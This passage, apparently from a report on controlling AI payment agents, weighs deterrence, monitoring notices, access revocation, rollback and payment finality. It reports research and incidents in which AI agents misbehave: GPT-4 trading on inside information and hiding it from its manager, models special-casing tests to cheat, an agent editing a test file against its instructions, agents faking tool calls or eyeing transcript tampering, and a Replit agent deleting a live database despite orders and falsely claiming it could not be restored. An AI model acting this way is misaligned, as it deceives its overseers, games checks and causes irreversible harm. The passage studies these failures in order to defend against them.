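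The difference affects what a control is worth. A monthly reconciliation that finds three frauds a year is a bargain if it also deters another thirty, but if it deters none, the company has to justify the cost by the three it finds.

### Becker's model of deterrence

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treats an offence as a choice that people make when they expect to come out ahead. In a simple version, the actor is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters, and loses the gain if caught. Offending then pays when

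(1 − p) × G > p × F

where p is the chance of detection, G is the gain and F is the penalty.

Suppose a clerk can make $1,000 by approving a false invoice, and the company detects one such invoice in ten. The expected gain is 0.9 × $1,000, or $900. If dismissal and prosecution would cost the clerk the equivalent of $20,000, the expected penalty is 0.1 × $20,000, or $2,000, so the clerk can expect to lose more than he gains. At this rate of detection, any penalty above $9,000 would outweigh the expected gain.

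Without a penalty, the right-hand side is zero and the expected gain is still $900. Even at 99 percent detection, the fraud would be worth $10 on average. The clerk therefore expects to gain from fraud at every p below 1, even though the company takes back the gain each time it catches the clerk. If each attempt took $50 worth of effort, fraud would stop being worthwhile once detection rose above 95 percent, but a payment agent can make another false entry with almost no effort.

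In the model, a company can make up for fewer checks with harsher penalties. If it detected only 5 percent of false invoices, it would need a penalty of more than $19,000 to deter the clerk.

### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

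The finding that the severity of punishment matters less than the certainty of detection doesn't show that certainty would work with no consequences at all. The people in this research could expect something unpleasant after being caught, even if it was only an arrest and the shame of it. This makes the finding less encouraging for AI agents than it seems, since a company can make detection more certain but can't make an agent suffer.

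Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of making an audit certain in an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited 4 percent of projects but raised this to 100 percent for some villages. Olken measured missing expenditures by comparing the spending that villages reported with engineers' independent estimates of what each road had cost. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, missing expenditures fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percentage points. Encouraging villagers to take part in the monitoring had little average effect.

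The government told the villages in *Monitoring Corruption* that an audit was more likely, much as the Danish tax authority's letters warned taxpayers of an audit. Even when an audit was certain, more than two-thirds of the missing money was still unaccounted for. An auditor can visit a road and fail to find the fraud, or find it without anyone being punished, so both p and F may be fairly low even when an audit is certain.

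A weak penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which more parents came late to day-care centres after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as the price of coming late.

### When the instructions mention a fine

Experiments suggest that AI agents may not be indifferent to detection, even if they have nothing to lose. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 work as a trading agent in a simulation. As Okamoto and colleagues recount, it traded illegally on inside information when its manager pressed for better results, then concealed its reasoning in its report to the manager. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made the deception less frequent but did not eliminate it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it may only have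 been imitating how people behave in such stories, but an agent indifferent to detection would have had no reason to conceal anything.

Okamoto and colleagues tested Becker's prediction more directly, on twelve newer models. Each model advised a company on buying printer toner. A state regulation covered purchases above $1,000, and in its strictest wording it required suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some versions of the instructions also described enforcement:

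| Fine | Chance of an audit, as the model read it | Approximate expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | None mentioned | None |
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | $480 |
| $4,800 | "possible" | $2,400 |
| $7,200 | "likely" | $5,760 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended a certified supplier every time when the instructions used the strict wording and mentioned no fine. Adding the small fine lowered the rate to 34 percent, while the largest fine brought it back to 100 percent. Becker's model explains the recovery, because an expected fine of $5,760 outweighs a saving of $2,400, but it can't explain the initial drop, since a small fine should deter at least as well as none. Gemini seems to have treated the small fine the way the parents treated theirs.

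Other models behaved differently. Under the strict wording, Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100 to 48 percent with the small fine, but five of the twelve models stayed at 100. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. News of enforcement had a large effect on some models. With a more neutral wording and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent when it also read that a similar company had been fined.

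The company would have paid the fine in this experiment, so a model that responded to it was weighing its employer's costs, not a penalty to itself. This is useful to a deployer because an agent that nobody can punish can still take a large fine into account. But it may also conclude that a small fine is worth paying. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts of fines out of the instructions for models that react this way.

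### When the instructions mention an observer

Telling the agent that someone will check its work might be more effective. Two studies tried this with programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification. A model could pass every test only by cheating, for instance by adding code that returned the wrong answer for the one input in the faulty test.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave 20 such tasks to five models under several conditions. In half of the runs, they told the model in its instructions that a human auditor would review every file change. The odds of cheating were 40 percent lower in those runs, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Ozer and Nti later added two models and analyzed each model separately.

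Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested four one-sentence additions on 60 tasks with a single model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Three mentioned some kind of observation, and the fourth only stated a rule. The table compares the two studies:

| Study | What the added text said | Model | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | An AI reviewer will read the transcript | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 13% |
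| Ghosh | A person will review the work | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% |
| Ghosh | The session is recorded | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% |
| Ghosh | Do not special-case tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% |
| Ozer and Nti | A human auditor reviews every change | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Ozer and Nti | The same | Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Ozer and Nti | The same | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
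| Ozer and Nti | The same | Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Ozer and Nti | The same | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Ozer and Nti | The specification takes priority over the tests | The five models above | 88% | 0% |

A notice of observation made a large difference to some models and none to others. How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks in Ghosh's baseline but in none of the 120 attempts that Ozer and Nti ran with different tasks and instructions. A company therefore can't rely on published results to predict how its agent will respond, and has to test the notice on its own invoices and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

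Studies of other behaviour also have mixed results. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) measured how often models admitted that a hint in the question had influenced them. They admitted it in 20.7 percent of cases normally and 21.8 percent when told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models' internal processing to make them more or less likely to treat a task as a test, with varying effects on their behaviour.

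In one experiment, telling AI agents that they were monitored had the opposite of the intended effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, formed 420 teams of agents with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks there. Half of the teams also read that a human auditor reviewed the chat, and prohibited discussion doubled in those teams. The agents may have seen the auditor as another reader who would want to know about their problems.

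### Fear of a sanction or a learned response?

The notice "This session is recorded" may reduce cheating simply by signaling to a model that the task calls for careful conduct. Language models learn from human writing, in which people behave better when somebody is watching, and developers train them further to follow instructions. A drop in cheating after such a notice therefore doesn't prove that the model fears being caught.

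Several of Ghosh's results support this explanation. The most effective sentence stated a rule and did not mention an observer. Ghosh also gave the model a second tool, falsely described as private and unrecorded, to see whether cheating would move there. A model deterred by observation would use that tool to cheat. But the model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had no such tool, and it did not use the private tool to write any of the four cheats. The test was large enough to rule out a full return to normal levels of cheating, but it could have missed a smaller shift.

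In an earlier part of the study, the models also admitted the cheat in all 55 cheating runs when Ghosh asked for a final report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had never mentioned it before being asked. Their silence looks more like an omission than an attempt to escape punishment, although the request for "anything they should know" made disclosure easy. Ghosh concludes that it is impossible to tell the effect of being reminded of the rule from the effect of expecting detection with these data.

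Ozer and Nti found that, with the auditor notice, DeepSeek and Qwen thought about detection more often when they cheated, but neither cheated noticeably less. The share of cheating runs in which the model considered whether someone would notice rose from 18 to 53 percent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 percent for Qwen. In one run, Qwen edited a test file against its instructions and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary.

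Other evidence suggests that some agents do try to avoid detection. Ozer and Nti cite the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts. At least 20 percent of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. An agent that fears nothing can still have a reason to hide a shortcut, because a reviewer who notices it will probably reject the work and leave the task unfinished.

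A company can depend less on a model's learned response to the prospect of detection than it could on fear. A clerk's fear comes from the clerk's circumstances and grows if the company doubles its checks. A model's response depends on wording and on training that the deployer did not choose, and nothing in these experiments shows that it would grow with the true rate of detection. Notices take so little effort that the company may as well use one that works in its tests, but telling the agent about reconciliations is not a reason to perform fewer of them.

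The evidence on clear rules is also mixed. Ozer and Nti eliminated cheating in all 280 runs by stating that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. But in the negotiation experiment by Shi and colleagues, rules in the prompt did not help at all against buyers who tried to manipulate the agent. Okamoto and colleagues found that, with the neutral wording and a small fine, mentioning a deadline in the request reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. An explicit order to obey the law fully restored compliance in only one of them. This matters for agents that pay invoices, because invoices often come with a deadline and a plea for quick payment.

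### Withdrawing access, retraining and liability

Since the company can't rely on deterring the agent, it needs other ways to make detection count. The simplest is to withdraw the agent's access after a violation. Suppose an agent repeatedly makes wrong payments of $2,000, the company detects each one with probability p, and the first detection ends its access immediately. On average, the agent gets (1 − p) / p wrong payments past the company before this happens:

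| Chance of detecting each wrong payment | Undetected payments before removal | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | $18,000 |
| 50% | 1 | $2,000 |
| 90% | 0.11 | $222 |

Better detection reduces the loss here even though the penalty is zero and the agent doesn't care. But the calculation assumes that the company finds each wrong payment before the agent makes the next one. With a monthly reconciliation, the payment agent could make thousands more payments before anyone revoked its login. Fast detection therefore matters much more for removal than for deterrence, since a clerk may fear an audit next month as much as one tomorrow.

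To remove a faulty agent, the company may also have to suspend the version of the model the agent runs on everywhere it is in use. If the company only revokes one login and then starts another copy of the same model with the same instructions, the new agent is effectively the same as the old one. Suspending the model is hard without a fallback, because people would have to take over the work, so a company that has dismissed its accounts staff may keep a faulty agent running.

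A deployer can also reduce an agent's access gradually. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which AI sellers lose reputation when customer complaints exceed a tolerated level. A seller told to lie just enough to stay within that level misjudged it, lied far more often and lost its reputation. A rule that responded to every excess complaint contained this seller better than one that responded only when complaints crossed a threshold, because under the second rule the seller could make sales between alarms. Similarly, a deployer could lower the payment agent's daily limit after each confirmed error and raise it again after a month without one. A lower limit reduces the possible loss even if it doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

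Retraining changes what a model tends to do, so it doesn't rely on deterrence. It can also correct every copy at once, whereas dismissing a dishonest clerk deters the others only if they hear about it. But Ozer and Nti warn that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intent. Most deployers can't retrain a model they rent from a vendor, but they can report the failure, rewrite the instructions or change vendors. They then need to test the result as they would a new employee.

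Legal liability can still deter the people and companies behind the agent. Suppose a second reviewer would cost a company $60,000 a year, and doing without one adds a 5 percent yearly chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so hiring the reviewer saves money. If three-quarters of the loss would fall on customers or suppliers, the company's own expected loss is only $25,000, and it saves money by not hiring the reviewer. Making the company liable for the whole loss would restore its financial reason to hire one.

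Liability matters less for the payment agent than for many others, because the deployer usually loses its own money when the agent makes a wrong payment. Citigroup, for example, added its missing basket limit two years before regulators fined it, probably both because it had lost its own money and because it might be fined. Where an agent mostly endangers other people's money or data, the deployer has less to lose, so liability matters more.

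It is harder to decide what a developer should be liable for, because it can repair a fault in the model for every customer but doesn't decide whether a deployer lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details. It seems sensible to hold each of them responsible for what it could have prevented. Even then, nobody will be liable for a wrong payment that nobody finds. An executive's fear of a lawsuit also won't stop the agent from making a wrong payment unless it leads the deployer to set limits and reviews.

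### An agent with nothing to gain

Becker's model also supports a more reassuring argument. An agent has no debts or bank account, so its gain from stealing, G, should be zero. If the agent gains nothing, the company doesn't need a penalty to deter it. Much of internal control exists to stop employees from enriching themselves, so a deployer might expect to need less of it for an agent.

The argument holds for ordinary theft, but an agent can gain from breaking other rules. Ozer and Nti point out that a model can take the same shortcut as a person without feeling tempted, because the shortcut helps it reach its objective. In their experiment the objective was to pass the tests, and five of seven models cheated to do so. In the toner experiment, models broke the regulation to save their employer money. People can also supply the motive. A manager who wants a false invoice paid, or a stranger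 who hides instructions in one, needs only an agent that follows the instructions it reads.

A payment agent's frauds are therefore likely to differ somewhat from a clerk's. The agent is unlikely to invent a supplier and keep the money, and more likely to record a delivery that never arrived so that an invoice will match, or to close a gap in the ledger with an unrelated entry, as some models did in the AccountingBench test. Nobody profits from such an entry, so an investigator who looks for a beneficiary will not find one.

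The company has some influence over this kind of gain. Suppose it judges the agent by the number of invoices it clears, and an invoice with a missing receipt doesn't count unless the agent pays it. A false receipt is then the only way to get credit, and with no penalty, it is worth trying unless detection is certain. If the company gives the same credit for reporting the missing receipt as for paying the invoice, even a small chance of detection makes cheating the worse choice, because the agent would be risking credit it could get for certain by being honest. An agent may not literally calculate this way, but the sentence that ended the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment included a similar assurance. The company could state in the payment agent's instructions that an unpaid invoice with an accurate explanation counts as finished work.

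## When can an agent's mistake be undone?

Whether a company can get a wrong payment back depends largely on time. A corrective control works only if someone finds the mistake and responds before the effect becomes final, which means that

D + R < W

where D is the detection lag, R is the time the company then needs to respond, and W is the time until the effect is final. If the payment agent releases a wrong payment at noon and the bank sends the day's payments at six, W is six hours. A check at three o'clock that leads to a cancellation by four is in time. After six, the company can no longer stop the payment and has to try to get it back.

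### Reversal, compensation and restoration

When the chair supplier received $2,000 twice, the company had to correct the ledger and recover the money. Correcting the ledger is easy because the company controls it. An accountant posts an opposite entry to fix the balance, and leaves the wrong entry in place so that a reviewer can later see what happened.

Recovering money that an agent spent by mistake requires compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for an order. Compensation usually needs someone else's cooperation and rarely puts everything back as it was. If the agent orders forty chairs by mistake, the supplier may take three weeks to return the $2,000, or charge a fee for taking the chairs back.

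Restoring from a backup replaces damaged data with an earlier copy. If the agent wipes the supplier list at four in the afternoon and the last backup is from midnight, the company gets its list back but loses sixteen hours of changes, including the correct ones.

None of this helps with a disclosed secret. If the agent emails suppliers' bank details to a stranger, the company can delete its own copy of the message, but the stranger still has the details. A leaked password is a partial exception because the company can change it, but that does not undo anything an intruder has already done with it.

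*Revisable by Design* (2026) draws a similar line for AI agents. Software can always cut back an agent's context (the text it is working from) to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse changes the agent has made in the outside world. The paper classes an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or the cost is prohibitive. It treats reversibility as a property of the task that follows from the agent's tools, so a deployer could assess it before the agent starts. That seems right for a database but too simple for payments, because the same payment tool can send $2,000 to a supplier the company has used for ten years, who will return it, or to a fraudster who empties the account within the hour.

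### Two errors at Citigroup

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, trace the error to a sanctions filter that had stopped four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. A second employee, assigned to check the entry, also missed the error.

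Ninety minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank; the entry had only moved between two of its own ledger accounts. According to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), a spokesperson said that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving. The first claim is plausible, since the bank was worth about $150 billion, but it doesn't apply to smaller errors. Three extra zeros would have turned $280 into $280,000, which a bank can easily send.

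The Revlon payment of 11 August 2020 did leave the bank. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), from the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, contains a detailed chronology. Citibank, the group's main banking subsidiary, administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its loan software was to enter a repayment of the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account, so that the principal would stay in the bank. According to the manual, staff had to fill in three fields to redirect it.

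All three people who reviewed the payment believed that one field was enough. Their errors were almost perfectly correlated, so the second and third approvals added very little protection. The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount. The employee clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave. Citibank had sent the lenders $894 million of its own money by shortly after 6 p.m.

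At about nine the next morning, one of the three compared the previous day's credits and debits, as he did every day, and found the gap. Staff first blamed the software, and Citibank didn't ask for the money back until about 2:25 p.m. Fund managers acting for roughly 200 lenders returned about $385 million, but ten managers refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, since Revlon was close to collapse and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, while Citibank had just paid them in full.

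Citibank began suing on 17 August, and the trial court quickly ordered the managers not to move the money during the case. In 2021 the court ruled that they could keep it, under an exception for creditors who are paid what they are owed and don't know the payment was a mistake. The appeals court overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. In December the last lenders agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million, according to BNN Bloomberg, and the judge closed the case.

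| | Internal credit, 2024 | Revlon payment, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended amount | $280 | $7.8 million |
| Amount entered or sent by mistake | $81 trillion | $894 million |
| People who missed the error beforehand | 2 | 3 |
| Detection lag | 90 minutes | About 15 hours |
| Did money leave the bank? | No | Yes, the same evening |
| Time until the bank had reversed or settled it | Several hours after discovery | About 28 months |

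The 2024 error was harmless because the entry stayed in accounts the bank controlled, which left plenty of time to find it. Staff also found it much faster than they found the Revlon error, but a check 90 minutes after the final approval would still have been too late to stop the Revlon wires, which went out within minutes.

These are also two errors that became public. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and thirteen the year before, counting cases in which it processed a wrong amount but recovered the money. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so outsiders cannot tell how often banks across the industry recover the money.

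### When a payment becomes final

Settlement finality is the point after which the payer can no longer withdraw a payment within the system that carried it. Payment systems set this point very differently:

| Payment method in the US | When the payment becomes final | What the payer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wire over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank, normally the same day and often at once | Ask the recipient to return it, or sue |
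| Instant payment over FedNow | Within seconds | Ask the recipient to return it, or sue |
| Bank transfer over ACH, the network that processes transfers in batches | The payer can request a reversal for five banking days, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Ask the recipient to return it, or sue |
| Card payment | The cardholder can dispute the charge for weeks or months, for instance because the goods never arrived | Ask for a refund, or sue |

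An ACH reversal may still fail if the recipient has already withdrawn the money. Even when a payment is final, the recipient may not have a right to keep it. The Revlon wires were final on the first evening and no court reversed them, but the courts took two more years to decide whether the recipients could keep the money.

Whether the payment agent's mistakes can be undone depends as much on the payment method as on how quickly they are found. In the earlier bank reconciliation, the accountant found the duplicate payment of 14 March only after the end of the month. By then the five banking days for an ACH reversal had passed, and the company had to rely on the supplier's honesty. A daily comparison with the bank's records would have caught the mistake in time. If the payment had gone by wire, even a daily comparison would have been too late for a reversal. An agent that can choose between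 ACH and wire can therefore choose how long its mistakes remain reversible. A deployer can prevent this simply by giving the agent access to ACH only.

### Rollback and sagas

Databases solved this problem long ago for the data they hold by grouping changes into transactions. A database either completes all the changes in a transaction or discards them all. Suppose accounting software has to record an invoice, mark the delivery receipt as used and post the expense. If it crashes after the second change, the database rolls back (undoes) both changes made so far. Other users normally cannot see any of the changes until the final step, called the commit, so nobody will have acted on them before then.

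Rollback does not extend to the bank or the supplier, because the company's database has no control over theirs. Locking all the records until every party has finished would also stop other work for hours or days. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. A saga divides a long job into steps that each commit separately, and pairs every step with a compensating step. If the steps are T₁, T₂ and so on, their compensations are C₁, C₂ and so on, and the job fails after step j, the software runs

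T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent buys chairs in four steps. It reserves $2,000 in the budget, places the order, pays a deposit and emails the office manager a delivery date. If the supplier then cancels, the saga sends a correction to the office manager, claims back the deposit, closes the order and releases the budget, in that order. A careful designer puts the step that is hardest to compensate as late as possible, since most failures will then happen before it.

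*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires any policy that allows an action with outside effects to specify a compensating action too. Permission for the original action implies permission for the compensating one. A company must therefore plan for refunds before it lets an agent make payments. The paper acknowledges that an email cannot be unsent and that compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has already shipped goods because the first recorded a customer's payment, removing the payment record does not bring the goods back. According to the paper, the gap between its design and what current production software can do is largest for rollback.

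Restoring an agent to an earlier state without reversing its actions can make matters worse. Suppose the payment agent pays an invoice, crashes, and restarts from a copy of its memory saved before the payment. That copy shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, lists such duplicates among the main failures involving effects outside the agent. It recommends linking every effect to the records that justified it. If the company later finds that a supplier's record was false, it can use those links to list every payment that relied on that record.

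The survey also notes that an agent's short-lived credentials may have expired by the time someone discovers its mistake, so the agent can no longer run the compensating step. The survey found no work that measures how well systems undo a tool's effects in this situation. Expiry is still worth having, but the company should give the authority to reverse payments to someone else whose access will still be valid.

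### Agents with an undo function

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 build these ideas into agents, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, writes the compensating steps when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. A language model generates much of this recovery logic, so the compensating steps can contain the same kinds of mistake as the plan. STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, keeps a list of every action it has taken. After each group of actions, it judges whether the service has become worse. If so, a separate undo agent reverses the group. Its developers reported that STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. They compared whole systems, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the undo function.

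POLAR itself acts earlier, before a tool call runs. It looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call, scores how reversible the call is, and rejects it if the score is too low. This is a preventive control that tests for reversibility, and its reliability depends on how accurately it describes what each tool does.

Other systems return the agent and its computer to an earlier state together. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both from a checkpoint and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent decides when to go back by calling a rollback tool, for example because its recent steps contradict something it has already verified. The tool accepts only a written reason, and the request cannot change anything directly. This is a sensible division of duties, but the tool helps only with mistakes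 the agent notices, and an agent that has unknowingly misread an invoice has no reason to ask for a rollback.

All of these methods work best where the deployer controls the whole environment, such as files in a sandbox or settings in its own cloud account. They do not retrieve wire transfers, sent emails or disclosed data. Undo is uncommon even in research, where *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, or about 6 percent.

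*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool come with a declaration of whether an inverse exists, what compensation would cost, who has the authority to restore the earlier state, how long restoration remains possible, and whether the action discloses information. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. But those labels don't cover the rest of this information, and the standard warns against trusting them unless they come from a trusted source. The proposal is easy to apply to the payment agent because it has few tools. The paper's evaluation did not rerun agents with the declarations in place, so it is still unclear how many mistakes they would prevent.

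A reversible action can also do lasting harm before anyone reverses it. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that can recommend disconnecting a computer or disabling an account. An administrator can reverse either action in moments, but reconnecting a company's payment server after a day offline does not undo the disruption. A person therefore has to approve every such change. In the tests, the cycle from detection to approval took a median of 6.3 seconds, which leaves a person hardly any time to judge whether the recommendation is right.

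### How often agents do something irreversible

The best available estimate of how often agents' actions can't be undone comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions with its models, both in Claude Code and through the interface that other companies use to build their own agents. For the second group, it examined individual tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or sending a message. Only about 0.8 percent of these actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80 percent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and about 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way.

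The figure is reassuring, but it covers only how actions "appeared", because the ratings depend on what the interaction revealed about them. A deleted file looks the same whether or not the company has a backup, and an outsider may not be able to tell a test database from a live one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also notes that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Programmers usually keep every earlier version of their code, so their work is unusually easy to undo.

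The share also depends on how many harmless steps surround each consequential one. Suppose the payment agent makes 25 tool calls per invoice, 24 to read documents and one to release the money. If the company pays by wire, 4 percent of the agent's actions are irreversible, five times Anthropic's average. That is 10,000 irreversible actions a month. If the agent read each document twice, the percentage would fall by almost half, but the risk would be the same.

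### Deleted data and backups

Programming agents have already deleted live data, and whether the data could be recovered depended largely on where the backups were. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data, so the agent's command had evidently not reached the saved copies. A user who believed the agent's report might have given up on recoverable data.

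The backups were less well protected in a case that Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, made public in April 2026. A programming agent sent a single command to the company's hosting provider, Railway, that deleted both the live database and its backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume. Railway recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions take effect only after a delay. Both accounts come mainly from the affected customers, and two cases cannot show how often such deletions happen. Both deletions were detected quickly because a missing database, unlike a wrong payment, is hard to overlook.

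A backup is a corrective control only if the agent cannot delete it. The agent's login should have no rights over the backups, and preferably they should sit in an account with a different administrator. The company should also practise restoring them, because a backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete when the company needs it.

### Ways to buy time

Because an effect can become final within seconds, a deployer often gains more by delaying the effect than by speeding up detection. The simplest delay is a payment hold. If the company holds each payment for one working day before sending it, about $1 million of the agent's payments will be waiting at any time, and the company can cancel any of them without asking the recipient. The company can still pay suppliers on time if the agent processes their invoices a day earlier.

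A hold is useful only if someone or something checks the payments while they wait. Citibank's morning reconciliation found the Revlon error within minutes, but it compared completed transactions. A hold until noon would have helped only if the bank had compared the pending wires with the payments it expected to make. A program could compare each of the payment agent's pending payments with the approved invoices overnight and cancel those that do not match.

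A staged release limits the damage from errors that affect a whole batch. Suppose a faulty update shifts a column in the payment file, so that each supplier's money goes to the next supplier on the list. If the company sends 20 of the day's 500 payments first and compares the names and accounts at the bank before releasing the rest, the fault costs at most about $40,000 instead of $1 million. But this check would probably miss a single wrong invoice, which is more likely to be among the other 480 payments.

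Delayed deletion gives people time to recover data, just as a hold gives them time to cancel a payment. When the agent deletes a file, the software keeps it in a separate location for 30 days, and only an administrator can permanently delete it sooner. The main drawback is that some data should be erased immediately, such as personal records that the company has a legal duty to erase. Those deletions need a separate procedure in which a person confirms that they are required.

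Delays have drawbacks too, and it may be better to correct many small errors afterwards. Delays also don't help with effects that are final as soon as they occur, such as a disclosure, or an intrusion into another company's systems, which the deployer has no right to repair. The deployer has to block the actions that cause these effects or require approval beforehand. The payment agent never needs to send suppliers' bank details to an outside address, so the deployer can block that entirely. The agent may occasionally need to pay a new supplier by wire, and a person should then phone the supplier before releasing the money, using the number in the signed contract and not the one on the invoice.

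## Why do organizations so often detect and correct instead of blocking in advance?

Phoning every supplier before paying would prevent many wrong payments. But for a company that makes 10,000 payments a month, five-minute calls would take 833 hours, the work of about five full-time employees, and nearly all the calls would confirm that the invoice was right. Companies therefore reserve such checks for unusual payments, pay the rest without calling, and look for mistakes afterwards.

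Benchmarking figures on automation roughly indicate how little companies block with software. About three-quarters of companies have automated half or less of their primary controls, and a check that a person carries out can't work as an unattended hard block. The automated share is only an upper limit on the share of hard blocks. The figures also don't measure how many manual controls are detective, because approvals, which are preventive, are often manual too.

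The most obvious reason to check payments afterward is that checking them in advance causes delay. If one payment in 200 is wrong, a check that holds every payment delays 199 proper ones to stop one bad one. Some suppliers give a 2 percent discount for payment within ten days, so a slow check can cost the buyer $40 on a $2,000 invoice. That is more than the average loss from wrong payments, which at that error rate is $10 per invoice.

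The people who write rules also can't foresee every legitimate case. If a pipe bursts on a Sunday, someone will call a plumber without first creating a purchase order, and a rule that blocks invoices without purchase orders will block the plumber's. The company can add an exception for emergencies, but then it needs a way to tell whether a claimed emergency is real, which is easier afterward, when someone can inspect the pipe.

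Evidence improves with time. A month after a payment, the company has the supplier's statement and the bank's record, and knows whether anyone has complained. It might take one invoice that is 2 percent too high for a slip, but not twelve in a row from the same supplier. And when a mistake is easy to reverse, such as a wrong entry in its own ledger, the company loses little by waiting for better evidence.

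### Access first, review later

Organizations sometimes deliberately allow emergency access and review it afterwards, because refusing it could do far more harm than an occasional misuse. Suppose the payroll program fails on the last night of the month, and the only administrator available has no right to change live data. Many companies let the administrator open a special login by giving a reason. The login expires after a few hours, the software records everything done with it, and a manager reads the record the next morning. Hospitals do the same for doctors who need the file of a patient not assigned to them, and call it "breaking the glass".

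The arrangement is sound if the access actually ends and somebody reads the record. Brokers face a similar problem when they raise a trading limit for a few hours. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, lists failings at firms that include not requiring approval for such changes, not documenting the reasons, and not making sure that the limits went back to their old values.

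A payment agent shouldn't be able to override its own limit in an emergency. A fraudster could easily exploit that by marking an invoice "urgent", and the prospect of a manager reading the log in the morning may not deter the agent. It is safer for a person to release the urgent invoice, which leaves the agent's limit in place for the day's other 499.

### Do employees mind being blocked?

Blocking an action in advance might also lower morale. A clerk who can't pay $50 without permission may feel distrusted and stop taking care over the work, whereas a later review leaves the clerk free to use judgement. Christ, Emett and colleagues (2012) compared the two approaches in an experiment, reported in *The Effects of Preventive and Detective Controls on Employee Performance and Motivation*.

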